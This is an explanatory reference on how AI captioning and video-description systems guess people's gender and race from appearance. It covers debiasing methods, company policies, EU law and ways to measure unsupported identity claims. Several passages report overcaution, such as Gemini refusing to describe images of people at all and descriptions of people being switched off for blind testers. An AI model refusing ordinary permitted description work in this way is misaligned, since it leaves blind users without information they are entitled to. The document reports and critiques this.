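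In tests of Equalizer, a captioning system with two new penalties, only a wrong "man" or "woman" counted as an error, and neutral words were accepted. Without the penalties, the same system had an error rate of 12.8% on pictures with about three men for every woman and 19.3% on a set with equal numbers, probably because it had learned to predict men more often. Equalizer made fewer errors than earlier systems, based its gendered words on the person in the picture more often, and used words such as "person" when it was less confident.

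Hendricks and colleagues made progress on stopping models from guessing gender from the setting, but their method still lets models guess it from appearance. They treated the gender in the human captions as correct, though they acknowledge that nobody asked the people pictured. Their labels therefore record how people look, which doesn't settle their gender. In the opening shot of the chilli clip, Equalizer's training would discourage it from using the kitchen as evidence of gender. But if caption writers usually call people with cropped hair men, the confidence penalty would push it towards calling Ruiz a man.

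How researchers score neutral words affects whether such training seems to work. In their tests of example pictures in prompts, Xiang and colleagues also don't count "person" as an error. But they separately record whether a caption reveals a gender, and a neutral caption gets zero on that measure. A developer trying to improve both scores would have a reason to train the model not to say "person", even when nothing in the picture establishes the person's gender.

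### Removing the gender signal from a finished model

Retraining a large multimodal model is expensive, so some researchers now intervene while a finished model is running. For example, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *BioPro* to remove gendered words only when a person's gender is unclear from the picture.

The model turns a picture and its prompt into long lists of numbers. To find which part of these numbers represents gender, Lin and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of computer-generated pictures that are alike except that one shows a man and the other a woman. Subtracting one picture's numbers from its partner's cancels most of what they share, such as the background, and leaves mainly the difference in gender. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, then finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most.

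BioPro removes those directions from the numbers for a new picture. In a simplified case with only two numbers, suppose the first carries gender and the second carries everything else. A picture represented as (3, 4) would become (0, 4). In a real model, each direction combines many numbers, so the calculation is:

H′ = H − UUᵀH

Here H contains the original numbers, and the columns of U are the gender directions. UUᵀH is the part of H that lies along those directions, and H′ is what remains. The model then writes its caption from H′.

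Doing this to every picture would remove gender everywhere, so BioPro first measures how strong the gender signal is. Lin and colleagues compared signals for COCO pictures with clear and unclear gender and chose the threshold that best separates the two groups. BioPro changes only pictures whose signal is below the threshold. A setting controls how much weight is given to keeping gendered words in descriptions of the clear pictures, and lowering it makes the system more cautious.

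In one example from Lin and colleagues, the open model LLaVA-1.5 describes "a young man" in a blue shirt and red hat riding a skateboard. With BioPro, the caption says "a person", which removes the age as well as the gender, but keeps the shirt, hat and skateboard. BioPro doesn't change a caption about a woman in a coat and scarf talking on the phone. Lin and colleagues report that it reduced gender bias for pictures where the person's gender was unclear and preserved gendered words where it was clear.

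BioPro is better suited to today's models than Equalizer because it needs no retraining, and it can make "person" the default for a distant or hidden figure. But its threshold depends on how strongly someone looks like a man or a woman to the model. If Ruiz's cropped hair and build produce a strong male signal, BioPro will leave "man" in place. It would help least with people whose gender the model confidently gets wrong.

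Lin and colleagues worked with still images, and video would create two further difficulties. The strength of the gender signal could change from shot to shot, so a system would need to make one decision per person rather than one per frame. The method also relies mainly on the picture to infer gender, so it provides no way to determine that "woman" has become acceptable once a colleague has said "she". In principle, a system could remove the gender signal for everyone and restore a pronoun only where the transcript, the script or the person's own statement supports it.

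A general instruction to be fair may also lead a model to withhold too much. Lin and colleagues cite research in which text-only language models became worse at recognising differences that matter when prompted to correct their own bias. If the same effect occurred in video description, a model would leave out relevant details, such as which characters in a film about racism are Black and which are white. A prompt that specifies which kinds of evidence permit an identity claim would be less likely to cause this than a general instruction to be fair.

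Equalizer and BioPro's captioning method address gender and would be harder to extend to race. Researchers could create pairs of pictures that differ only in a person's apparent race and remove that difference in the same way. But skin tone would be a large part of the difference, so the model might stop writing "Hispanic" but also lose the information it needs to write "brown skin".

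## What released products say about people, and what the law restricts

Companies that offer automatic descriptions to the public differ on which identity words their systems may use, and some have different rules for two of their own products. Most of these rules concern photographs, but they matter for video because developers often build video description on the same models, as VideoA11y did with GPT-4V.

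### What four companies decided

In 2016 Facebook launched automatic alt text, which writes short descriptions of uploaded photographs for screen readers to read aloud. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, worked out the company's rules from its research paper, website and statements to the press. Facebook had 30 people pick out the most prominent things in photographs from a random sample of 200,000. It took the 200 most common answers and removed 103. These included "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", because gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph may show. The company also dropped "young" and "happy" as too dependent on context. It kept "beard" and "jewelry", though many listeners will guess a gender from those words.

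Facebook's rule on race was looser. The system normally had to be about 80% confident before using a word, and a company representative said it would need much more confidence for race. For a few sensitive concepts, the threshold was as high as 98%, according to the research paper. A high threshold prevents some wrong labels, but a guess based on appearance doesn't establish anyone's race, even at 98% confidence.

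Facebook also tried giving its confidence for each word. Blind users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", so the company began every description with "Image may contain" instead. That phrase applies equally to a tree and to a person's race, so it doesn't help listeners tell a guess from an observation.

In 2020 Google changed its Cloud Vision service, which labels pictures for other companies' software, to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes a spokesperson who said Google made the change because gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". Keyes made the same argument about face-analysis software. According to Hanley and colleagues, Amazon's equivalent service was still sorting faces into male and female a year later.

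In June 2022, Microsoft closed the gender, age and emotion predictions in its Face service to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It was worried that customers would use the predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It also retired the detection of hair, facial hair and make-up, which are visible traits. *How Computers See Gender* had recommended nearly the opposite, replacing gender labels with labels such as "long hair".

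Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and kept the retired features for products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The exception makes sense in terms of misuse, because a blind person asking about a photograph usually isn't deciding whether to give someone a job or a loan. But it doesn't make the predictions more accurate, and if the software gets someone's gender wrong because of a haircut, a blind user is less likely to notice than a sighted user would be.

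OpenAI faced the question in 2023, when it gave GPT-4 the ability to analyse pictures. It tested the new version, GPT-4V, with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people. The pilot began in March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, says the model refuses requests to identify people, state sensitive traits "(e.g. age, race)" or make ungrounded inferences about them. An inference is ungrounded if neither the picture nor the user's text justifies it. One of OpenAI's examples of a request for such an inference is "what job does she have?", which already takes the person's gender for granted.

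Gender isn't on the list of sensitive traits. OpenAI tested how accurately the model recognised gender, race and age, and the card ends with the question of whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures at all. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4V refused every request for an ungrounded inference. Those were direct requests, such as a question about someone's personality type, so the tests don't show how often the model would call a stranger "a man" when a user asked only what was in the picture.

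### What outside testers found

In *Automating media accessibility* (2024), Bergin and Oppegaard had AI systems describe portraits, then gave the descriptions to image generators to see what kind of person they would draw. Oppegaard's *A Strange New World* (2025) summarises the results for six or seven systems, which described 125 portraits and a photograph of Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president. The descriptions included age and gender cues about two-thirds of the time. The systems misidentified long-haired men as women and short-haired women as men, and all of them avoided describing race and body shape.

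These tests date from November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and the systems were crude. One described Harris, who was 58, as a "32-year-old woman." Another described her as drinking from a glass, although there was no glass and she was wearing a face mask.

Oppegaard also reports that all the systems were biased towards white men. The second half of the experiment suggests one way this could happen even though the descriptions left race out. A picture generator has to give a person some skin colour, so if the text doesn't mention one, it uses whatever its training has made most likely. Similarly, a listener may assume that anyone described without a racial label is white.

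*Emotions offstage*, a 2025 conference paper by Ramos and Meseguer, compared six newer tools on eight pictures that showed disability, ethnicity, sexual and gender diversity, or sexual violence. The tools were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Azure AI Vision and Seeing AI, the iPhone's VoiceOver, and Zapia, an assistant that works in WhatsApp. For a picture of a fashion model, Seeing AI wrote "person", while ChatGPT, Azure, VoiceOver and Zapia used feminine words. Gemini declined to give details of race, ethnicity, nationality, age, religion or social class, but then wrote that the picture appeared to show a woman and gave her name.

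Gemini's answer about a child in a wheelchair shows the risk more clearly. It included the same cautious statement about race but still guessed the child's gender, calling the child a boy. ChatGPT and Zapia called the child a girl, so at least one of these answers must be wrong.

Seeing AI wrote "person" for the fashion model and Azure wrote "woman", even though Microsoft had kept gender prediction for Seeing AI and withdrawn it from the Face service. The 2022 decision applied to the Face service's gender feature, not to every Microsoft system that writes captions, so developers can't assume that a company's announcement about one product covers the others.

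Some of the answers were in Spanish, which makes neutral wording harder. For a picture of someone with a rainbow-coloured mohican, Zapia and Seeing AI both used "person", but Zapia also wrote "el motociclista" (the motorcyclist) and Seeing AI wrote "el jinete" (the rider), both masculine forms. "The cook" is gender-neutral in English, but a describer writing in Spanish has to choose between "el cocinero" and "la cocinera", or write something like "la persona que cocina" (the person who is cooking), which is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender.

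Six tools and eight pictures are too few to rank the products, which will all have changed since. But two sets of tests, more than two years apart, found much the same pattern, in which the tools left out race but guessed gender.

Some newer systems seem to leave out gender and race. Oppegaard (2026), in *We Can Simply Rely on AI for Alt-Text*, writes that AI companies are mostly taking "a purposeful pass" on gender, race and age. His example is an AI description of a photograph from a Canadian park brochure, which begins "A determined hiker walks through a rugged mountainous landscape". The hiker's gender isn't mentioned, but "determined" is still a guess about the hiker's state of mind.

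### Is there a good reason to guess gender but not race?

There are reasonable arguments for being stricter about race than about gender. Models' outputs match existing labels much more often for gender than for race, especially when the people are Latino or Southeast Asian. Searchable racial labels could also easily be used to persecute people. Gender is harder to avoid, since most languages mark it in pronouns and many mark it in nouns. In a scene with one man and one woman, "he" and "she" are also the quickest way to tell listeners who is doing what.

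This supports caution about race, but it doesn't make a haircut better evidence of gender. Gender errors still fall mostly on people whose looks are unusual for their gender, and misgendering seemed to hurt the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed more than mistakes about race did. Facebook faced much the same considerations and chose the opposite policy, banning gender words while leaving some room for racial ones.

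Human institutions can be inconsistent in the same way. Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's rules with those of two American museums that write descriptions by hand. Both museums recommend using racial and ethnic terms mainly when the describer knows the person's identity, and describing skin tone otherwise. But the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York allows describers to state a gender that is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The "or" lets a describer rely on clothes and manner alone, although the same guidelines say to make no assumptions about gender.

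Fear of embarrassment probably explains part of the difference. Oppegaard attributes companies' silence to the "political peril of making public mistakes". The mistake Facebook's researchers had in mind was a Google tool's labelling of photographs of Black people as gorillas. Mistakenly calling someone "he" rarely makes the news, so companies have had less reason to worry about it.

On race, most of the tools Ramos and Meseguer tested were too cautious and left out even skin tone. Zapia was the exception, describing someone in one picture as a "dark-skinned, dark-eyed man". Skin tone and eye color are visible traits that a blind listener might want to know. The only guess about identity is "man", which the tool could have avoided by writing "person".

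### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from classifying individuals by their personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". The policies don't list those attributes or mention descriptions for blind people. A developer who used the model to label the race of everyone in a video would probably be breaking this rule, but one who asked only for a description probably wouldn't, even if the model wrote "Hispanic". OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners.

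OpenAI has kept testing its models for related problems. According to its *GPT-4o System Card*, outside testers looked for ungrounded inferences in a version of that model that accepted sound and video. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists the identification of sensitive traits among the risks that testers explored in the company's newest voice models. A system may also guess a person's gender or ethnicity from their voice, as it may from their face.

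OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a vision test that combines pictures with requests the company's rules disallow, and measures how often the model responds safely. This kind of test suits cases where the user asks for something forbidden. In video description, the request is innocent, but the model's answer can include a guess about a person's race, ethnicity or gender, even in a sentence about chopping chillies.

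OpenAI has also changed what it wants a model to do when it can't fully comply. In 2023 it trained GPT-4V to answer requests for ungrounded inferences with a short apology, and counted only brief refusals as correct in style. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a move from hard refusals to "safe-completions", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. The newer approach suits description much better, because a model asked for the cook's ethnicity could reply that it isn't stated in the video and that the cook has brown skin and cropped grey hair.

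### The EU's ban on biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using systems that sort individuals by biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

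Gender isn't on the list, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, which summarises the bans for its customers, doesn't add it. The Act also has a second tier of "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell if they meet extra requirements. This tier includes biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, but Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that draft guidelines published in 2026 leave out systems that assign an age or gender. A system that calls Ruiz a man because of her haircut therefore breaks neither rule, and many of the products have the same gap.

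The ban separates racial labels from visible traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, says that the ban covers a system claiming to infer race from someone's voice, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. Clothing is even further from the ban, because a system that follows a person by a red scarf or a blue jacket doesn't use biometric data at all, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The same draft excludes data about people who have died, which would take many people in old newsreels out of these rules.

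Whether ordinary video description falls under the ban depends mainly on its purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban applies only if a system analyses biometric data and its developer intends it to infer one of the listed traits. The law firm Freshfields reads the ban the same way. A system that narrates cookery videos and occasionally describes someone as "Hispanic" doesn't have that purpose, so it is probably outside the ban. A setting that announced everyone's race from their faces would be much more likely to be covered.

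Some doubt remains because the Act defines biometric data broadly, covering data that technical processing extracts from a face even if the data couldn't identify anyone. The Act exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service, such as a filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them, but only if the service strictly needs it for technical reasons. Audio description on a video platform might count as ancillary, but a system can narrate a video without racial labels. None of the examples that the Future of Privacy Forum reports involves description for blind people.

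The law is also unclear about ethnicity. The ban names race but not ethnic origin, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* places categorisation by ethnic origin in the high-risk tier. A feature designed to identify Hispanic people could therefore be banned or classed as high-risk, depending on how broadly a court read "race". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports an agreement in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules substantially.

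### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies separately and may cover more descriptions. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, among other sensitive facts, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case involving Meta that the prohibition covers any processing that allows such facts to be revealed. The EU's data protection authorities add that an inference can itself be sensitive data.

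The cook's ethnicity could therefore become sensitive data when a system writes "Hispanic", even though nobody had recorded it before. The AI Act's ban depends heavily on what the developer meant the system to do, but the GDPR's test depends on what the data reveals, so an incidental label that escapes the ban could still break the GDPR if the description concerns an identifiable person.

Replacing "Hispanic" with "brown skin" is legally safer but may not remove all doubt, because a court could decide that skin colour, a surname and a mention of Oaxaca together reveal ethnic origin. Gender isn't on Article 9's list, but it is still personal data, and the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Ruiz could use that right against a description that calls her a man, if she found out about it.

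The table gives a likely reading for four phrases that a system might base on the cook's appearance:

| Phrase | Banned by the AI Act? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Sensitive data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in a blue apron" | No | No | No |
| "with brown skin" | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| "a man" | No | No | No |
| "Hispanic" | Possibly, if the system's purpose is to infer it | Yes, if that is its purpose and the ban doesn't apply | Probably |

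The two laws could also conflict. A person's explicit consent may make an inference about race lawful under the GDPR while the AI Act still bans the system that makes it. The Future of Privacy Forum says that companies need more guidance on this. Producers can mostly avoid the problem by asking people to describe themselves, so that the system repeats their words, with consent, instead of inferring their race.

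### What refusals cost blind users

In 2023, The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had switched off descriptions of people for Be My Eyes testers and blurred the faces in their pictures. The testers could still get descriptions of their surroundings. They repeatedly told OpenAI that they wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. One was grateful for descriptions of relatives who had died. OpenAI responded that it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

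Sighted people get this information by looking, so withholding all of it is a serious loss to the user. The user loses far less when a system declines to name someone's race but still describes their hair, skin and clothes. For four of the eight pictures in Ramos and Meseguer's comparison, Gemini returned only a message that it couldn't yet help with images of people, without describing even the clothing or the setting.

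Some descriptions are poor for reasons other than caution about identity, though that caution is often blamed. An artist ran Facebook's system on famous photographs, and it described one of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". Adding "man" and "woman" would hardly have helped, because the listener needs to know who was in the car and why the picture matters. Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called Facebook's tool "famously useless in the blind community", and Hanley and colleagues attribute its mixed reception mainly to its lack of detail.

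The museums show that a describer can be careful about race and still give plenty of detail. Cooper Hewitt generally tells describers to share whatever they can see with people who can't see it. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, warns that avoiding difficult subjects leads to "implicit censorship". He still leaves out ethnicity while describing skin colour, "because one can be seen, and the other one is inferred".

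In its 2023 system card, OpenAI asks whether blind people should get "special consideration" when a company decides what a model may infer. Blind people have a strong case for an exception to rules that stop a model from describing faces at all, because those rules withhold what sighted people can see for themselves. Their case for being told a model's guesses about race and gender is weaker, because sighted people can't confirm those by looking either.

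How much this matters to viewers also depends on what other descriptions are available. Netflix's *Our Latest Steps to Make Content More Accessible* reports that the company added more than 13,000 hours of audio description in 2025, so someone watching a series there may not need an AI system. A cousin's wedding video will probably have no other description, but the cousin can tell the system who everyone is, which would help more than a better guess.

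A refusal is hardest to defend when users ask about pictures of themselves. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her appearance. A user like her can tell the app her gender and ethnicity once, and it can use those words whenever she asks how she looks. The app has to rely on her statement that the photograph shows her, so the same request could lead it to apply her details to a stranger.

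## How to measure unsupported identity claims

A developer who adds a rule against guessing to a prompt needs to know whether the system now guesses less. The scores researchers usually report for captions don't measure this, and some improve when a system guesses more.

### Why common scores miss the problem

The most common scores compare a system's description with a human-written reference. BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr reward shared words or phrases, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the collection. Suppose the reference for the chilli clip reads "A man chops chillies". A system that writes the same sentence gets full marks. "A person chops chillies" shares three of the four words and only one of the three two-word phrases, so it scores much lower. "A woman chops chillies" shares the same number of words and phrases, so a simple count of shared words penalises leaving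 gender out as heavily as stating a different one.

Rewriting every reference to say "person" would create a different error, because it would penalise a system for writing "she" even when a colleague in the video has called the person "she".

*Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) tested whether scores could tell good captions from bad ones equally well for men and women. CLIPScore, which needs no reference caption, showed a gender bias on more than half of the words tested. The word-overlap scores showed none because they match a caption's words against a reference caption. They are still a risky way to measure unsupported identity claims, since the reference may itself contain a guess.

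Some researchers use an AI model to judge video descriptions. For VideoA11y, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4V's descriptions as the "ground truth". They didn't give GPT-4o the video, so it couldn't check whether anything in the video supported a word like "man".

In *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals*, Baghel, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-VL to write the ground truth from three or four frames per clip. Two small models then described the same clips, and a fourth model scored their descriptions against Qwen's rather than against the video. If Qwen called someone a man because of a haircut, "man" would become the correct answer for every system in the test. The judge's objectivity scores also depended on how the researchers defined objectivity. For outdoor clips, the larger of the two small models was ahead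 under one definition (2.76 against 2.75 out of 5) and behind under another (4.9 against 5.1 out of 10).

Human raters can watch the video, but they still miss some guesses about identity when they give only a general rating for objectivity. VideoA11y's definition of objectivity rules out guessing race or gender "unless explicitly clear", but its example of good wording is "a woman and a man", so a rater could accept a gender inferred from appearance.

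Counting errors is more precise, but the usual definition of an error is too narrow. *Models See Hallucinations* (2023) counts text that contradicts the video or describes something that doesn't appear in it. Nothing in the chilli clip contradicts "Hispanic", so a rater could easily accept it. Similarly, the 24 error types that Rios and colleagues used include a wrong pronoun, but not an unsupported pronoun that happens to be right.

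### Bias amplification in captions

Captions can describe men and women differently even when every gendered word is correct. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) introduces a measure of this called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). It shows whether a captioning system adds bias beyond that in the human-written captions it was trained on.

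One study used COCO photographs labelled with the person's apparent gender. It replaced every gendered word in the captions with a blank, so that "a woman in a white dress" became "a ___ in a white dress", and then trained a classifier to predict the gender label from the remaining words. If captions described men and women in the same way, the classifier could do no better than chance.

Each caption scores the classifier's confidence if the prediction is right and zero if it is wrong. With equal numbers of men and women, unbiased captions would average 25 out of 100, because the classifier would be right half the time, with 50% confidence. The measure compares the averages for two sets of captions:

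LIC = average for the model's captions − average for the human captions

People use more varied words than models do, which would give the classifier extra clues. Hirota and colleagues therefore also blanked out any words in the human captions that the model never used.

The human captions scored about 39, well above 25. Captions from Oscar, the most accurate of the nine systems by the standard scores, scored 48.5, which gave it an LIC of 9.2. All nine systems had a positive LIC, so they all amplified the bias in the human captions.

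The most surprising result was for Equalizer, which Hendricks and colleagues had trained to stop inferring gender from surroundings. The extra training lowered its rate of wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised its LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. After choosing a gender word, Equalizer tended to add other words that people associate with that gender, even when the picture didn't show those things. A developer who checked only the gender words would have missed this.

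LIC can't replace a count of unsupported claims, though, because it blanks out the words that would have to be counted. A system could guess everyone's gender from their looks and still get a perfect LIC, provided it described men's and women's activities alike. LIC also requires a gender label for every person, and for COCO those labels are annotators' guesses.

The result also depends on the software that turns captions into numbers for the classifier. The oldest system in the study had an LIC of 3.7 with one such program and −0.8 with another. The negative score would mean that the system slightly reduced bias. Hirota and colleagues consider the measure robust because the same systems had the least and most bias whichever program was used. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites later work that found the scores inconsistent, and proposes a measure that also accounts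 for the direction of bias. For video description, the more relevant direction is from the setting to the person, as when a kitchen makes a model more likely to write "woman".

### Pronoun tests and unanswerable questions

A pronoun test makes a model choose between "his" and "her" for a person in a picture. *VisoGender* (2023) contains 690 pictures of people in 23 occupations, with templates such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". In a harder version, the picture shows two people and the pronoun refers to one of them, as in "the doctor and his/her patient". The test can show whether a model makes more mistakes with female doctors than with male ones.

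But VisoGender's labels record perceived gender, so a model that guessed gender from appearance exactly as the annotators did would get a perfect score. A version for testing descriptions would need "their" as a third option and evidence of gender from outside the picture. A tester could show a model the chilli clip with and without the colleague's remark, and expect it to use "her" only when the remark is included and "their" otherwise.

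Other tests include questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The best-known collection, BBQ, consists of short texts about people from different social groups, with questions about each text. The ambiguous texts don't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". *BiasFreeBench* (2025) uses 15,678 of these ambiguous cases, including 3,440 about race or ethnicity and 2,828 about gender identity.

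A model that always answered "unknown" would score perfectly on questions that the text leaves open, so a fair test also needs questions that the text answers. In one experiment in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), two small language models averaged above 90 out of 100 when the text supplied the answer, but scored below 10 when it didn't, because they rarely answered "unknown".

Video makes it easy to ask both kinds of question about the same person. After 20 seconds of the chilli clip, the right answer to "Is the cook a man or a woman?" is that there isn't enough information to tell. After 35 seconds, a good answer is that a colleague calls the cook "she". "Is the cook Hispanic?" can't be answered from the clip at either point.

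A model's answers to direct questions don't show what it includes in a description unprompted. Three of the four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested almost never mentioned gender when describing obscured figures, but readily guessed it when asked to. A model could also do the reverse, and decline to answer every direct question about gender but write "a man" in its narration.

### Pictures that differ only in the face

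When a system writes "a Black cook" for one photograph and "a cook" for another, the difference could come from the kitchen, the clothes or the lighting. Researchers can rule these out by making pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender.

Earlier collections of this kind, such as SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, relied largely on generated pictures. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with eight real photographs for each of six occupations, including cook. They used an AI image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five races and two genders, while keeping the background, clothes, pose and lighting the same. This produced 480 pictures.

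In one study, five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of people on who appeared to earn more, who appeared more educated and whom the user would feel safer approaching. Each pair appeared twice with the order reversed, and a comparison counted only if the model chose the same person both times. This removed 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer. In the rest, models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach, so the direction of the bias depended on the question.

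The study tested judgements about people, but its pictures could also be used to test descriptions. A researcher could ask a system to describe all ten versions of a cook and count how often it mentions race for each. Since only the face changes, any difference in mentions would have to come from the face. The researcher also wouldn't need to know any real person's identity. However, the edited faces reflect how an image generator depicts, say, a Latino man. The test would also show only whether a system mentions identity unevenly, not whether there is evidence for what it writes.

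Changing a video's soundtrack would take less work than editing a face in every frame. A tester could record the colleague's line three times, with "she", "he" and "they", and leave the picture unchanged. A system that uses the evidence would change its pronoun each time. If it wrote "he" for all three, it would be relying on the cook's looks.

### What recent video tests measure

*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tests 23 models on 30 tasks using 6,955 videos, making it one of the broadest recent tests. Models tended to stereotype people based on visible signs of gender or age, and adding text reduced this only a little. The benchmark also tests whether models infer private information from videos, but it doesn't trace each identity word in a description back to a source.

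Two other projects measure how people appear in AI-generated videos. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) used three multimodal models to assign a gender and ethnicity to people in 16 frames of each video. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) used the majority view of three human annotators, who could choose "Can't answer". Both methods are reasonable for invented people, who have no identity beyond their appearance, but applying them to Ruiz would produce several guesses instead of one.

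Tests of general accuracy are a better starting point because several report invented and omitted details separately. ARGUS, which the survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes, has one rate for incorrect statements in a video caption and another for missing details. *NOAH* (2025) has separate rates for invented and omitted events.

An evaluation needs to count both unsupported claims and omissions, because a system can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. *Vript* (2024) reports that shorter captions tend to contain fewer invented details, and accounts for this by combining the two kinds of error into a single F1 score. For identity, a combined score would hide which error a system makes, and this matters because an unsupported claim can harm the person on screen, while an omission mainly harms the listener.

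### A protocol for video descriptions

This reference combines these methods into the following protocol, which nobody has tested yet. It counts unsupported identity claims and, separately, established facts that the description should have included but left out.

1. List the evidence before reading any description. At least two raters watch the whole clip with sound. For each person on screen, they write down every fact about race, ethnicity or gender that something other than looks supports, with its source and the second at which it appears.
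2. Mark the facts that a description should state. A fact belongs in this group if it matters to the video and listeners can't already hear it.
3. Extract the identity claims from the description, including pronouns and gendered roles such as "waitress". "A Hispanic man" contains two claims.
4. Compare each claim with the list of evidence. A rater who marks a claim as supported has to name the source and the second. If something in the clip contradicts an unsupported claim, the rater records that too.
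5. Report the number of unsupported claims per person, the share of relevant facts omitted, and any differences between groups in how often the description states identity.

The order of the first three steps matters because a draft can influence the person checking it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners as they edited AI-written descriptions. The existing wording sometimes influenced their changes, and they didn't always correct subtle mistakes. A rater who has already read "A Hispanic man" may treat the surname Ruiz as confirmation.

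The first step is easy for some clips. In a self-description that Oppegaard quotes, Kamala Harris gives her name and says "my pronouns are she and her, and I am a woman". Most videos contain nothing this clear, and the list will be empty for many people.

Blind raters should take part in the second step because they know what they would miss. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026) divides its evaluation similarly. Sighted raters check descriptions against the picture, and blind and low-vision participants judge whether the soundtrack and narration make sense together.

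Raters should count a claim once per person described, however often the narrator repeats it. Otherwise a feature film would look far worse than a short clip because it has more pronouns. If the narrator calls the cook "he" in one shot and "she" in the next, those are two claims. Raters can log repetitions separately, since hearing a wrong "he" 50 times is worse for listeners than hearing it once.

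Raters also need a rule about when the evidence must appear. A system that describes a live broadcast can use only what has already happened. For a recording, evidence from any point in the file can support a claim, unless the filmmaker is deliberately keeping the fact secret. The rule for recordings will sometimes give credit for a lucky guess, because raters can't tell whether a system that wrote "she" at second 1 relied on the colleague's later remark or on the cook's appearance. The test with three soundtracks would distinguish between the two.

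### Scoring two systems and the chilli clip

The two main results are simple fractions:

unsupported claims per person = unsupported claims ÷ people described

omission rate = relevant established facts left out ÷ all relevant established facts

Suppose two systems describe the same 100 people, and raters have found 20 facts about identity that the descriptions should include. System A makes 60 identity claims, of which 15 state facts on the list and 45 have no support. System B makes none, because it calls everyone "a person".

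| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity claims | 60 | 0 |
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 0 |
| Unsupported claims per person | 0.45 | 0 |
| Relevant facts stated | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Omission rate | 25% | 100% |

System B never misgenders anyone, but it would make a film about racism impossible to follow. System A conveys most of what listeners need, but it makes three guesses for every established fact. System A's F1 score would be 37.5% and System B's would be zero, so a developer who looked only at F1 would choose the system that guesses. A system that stated 18 of the facts and made two unsupported claims would have 0.02 unsupported claims per person, and 10% of its claims would be unsupported. Both figures are far better than System A's, and the first is only slightly worse than System B's.

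Dividing the number of unsupported claims by the number of people described is safer than dividing it by the total number of claims. Dividing by claims gives System A a score of 75%, but it would give 100% to a system that described 100 people and made only one identity claim, based on someone's haircut.

Twenty facts are too few to estimate the omission rate precisely. If the 20 were a random sample, System A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. A test collection therefore needs many videos in which identity is established and matters, and many in which nothing establishes it.

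The first draft for the chilli clip was "A Hispanic man chops chillies". It contains two identity claims about one person, "Hispanic" and "man". No source in the clip supports either, and the colleague calls the person "she", which contradicts "man". The draft therefore scores 2.0 unsupported claims per person, one of them contradicted.

The narration's omission rate is undefined, because listeners can hear "she" for themselves and the clip contains no other relevant fact about identity that they would miss. Raters should write "none to omit" in such cases, because 0% would look like an achievement. If the caption had read "Dr Ana Ruiz, Zapotec cook" and the narration had left it out, the rate would be one out of one, or 100%.

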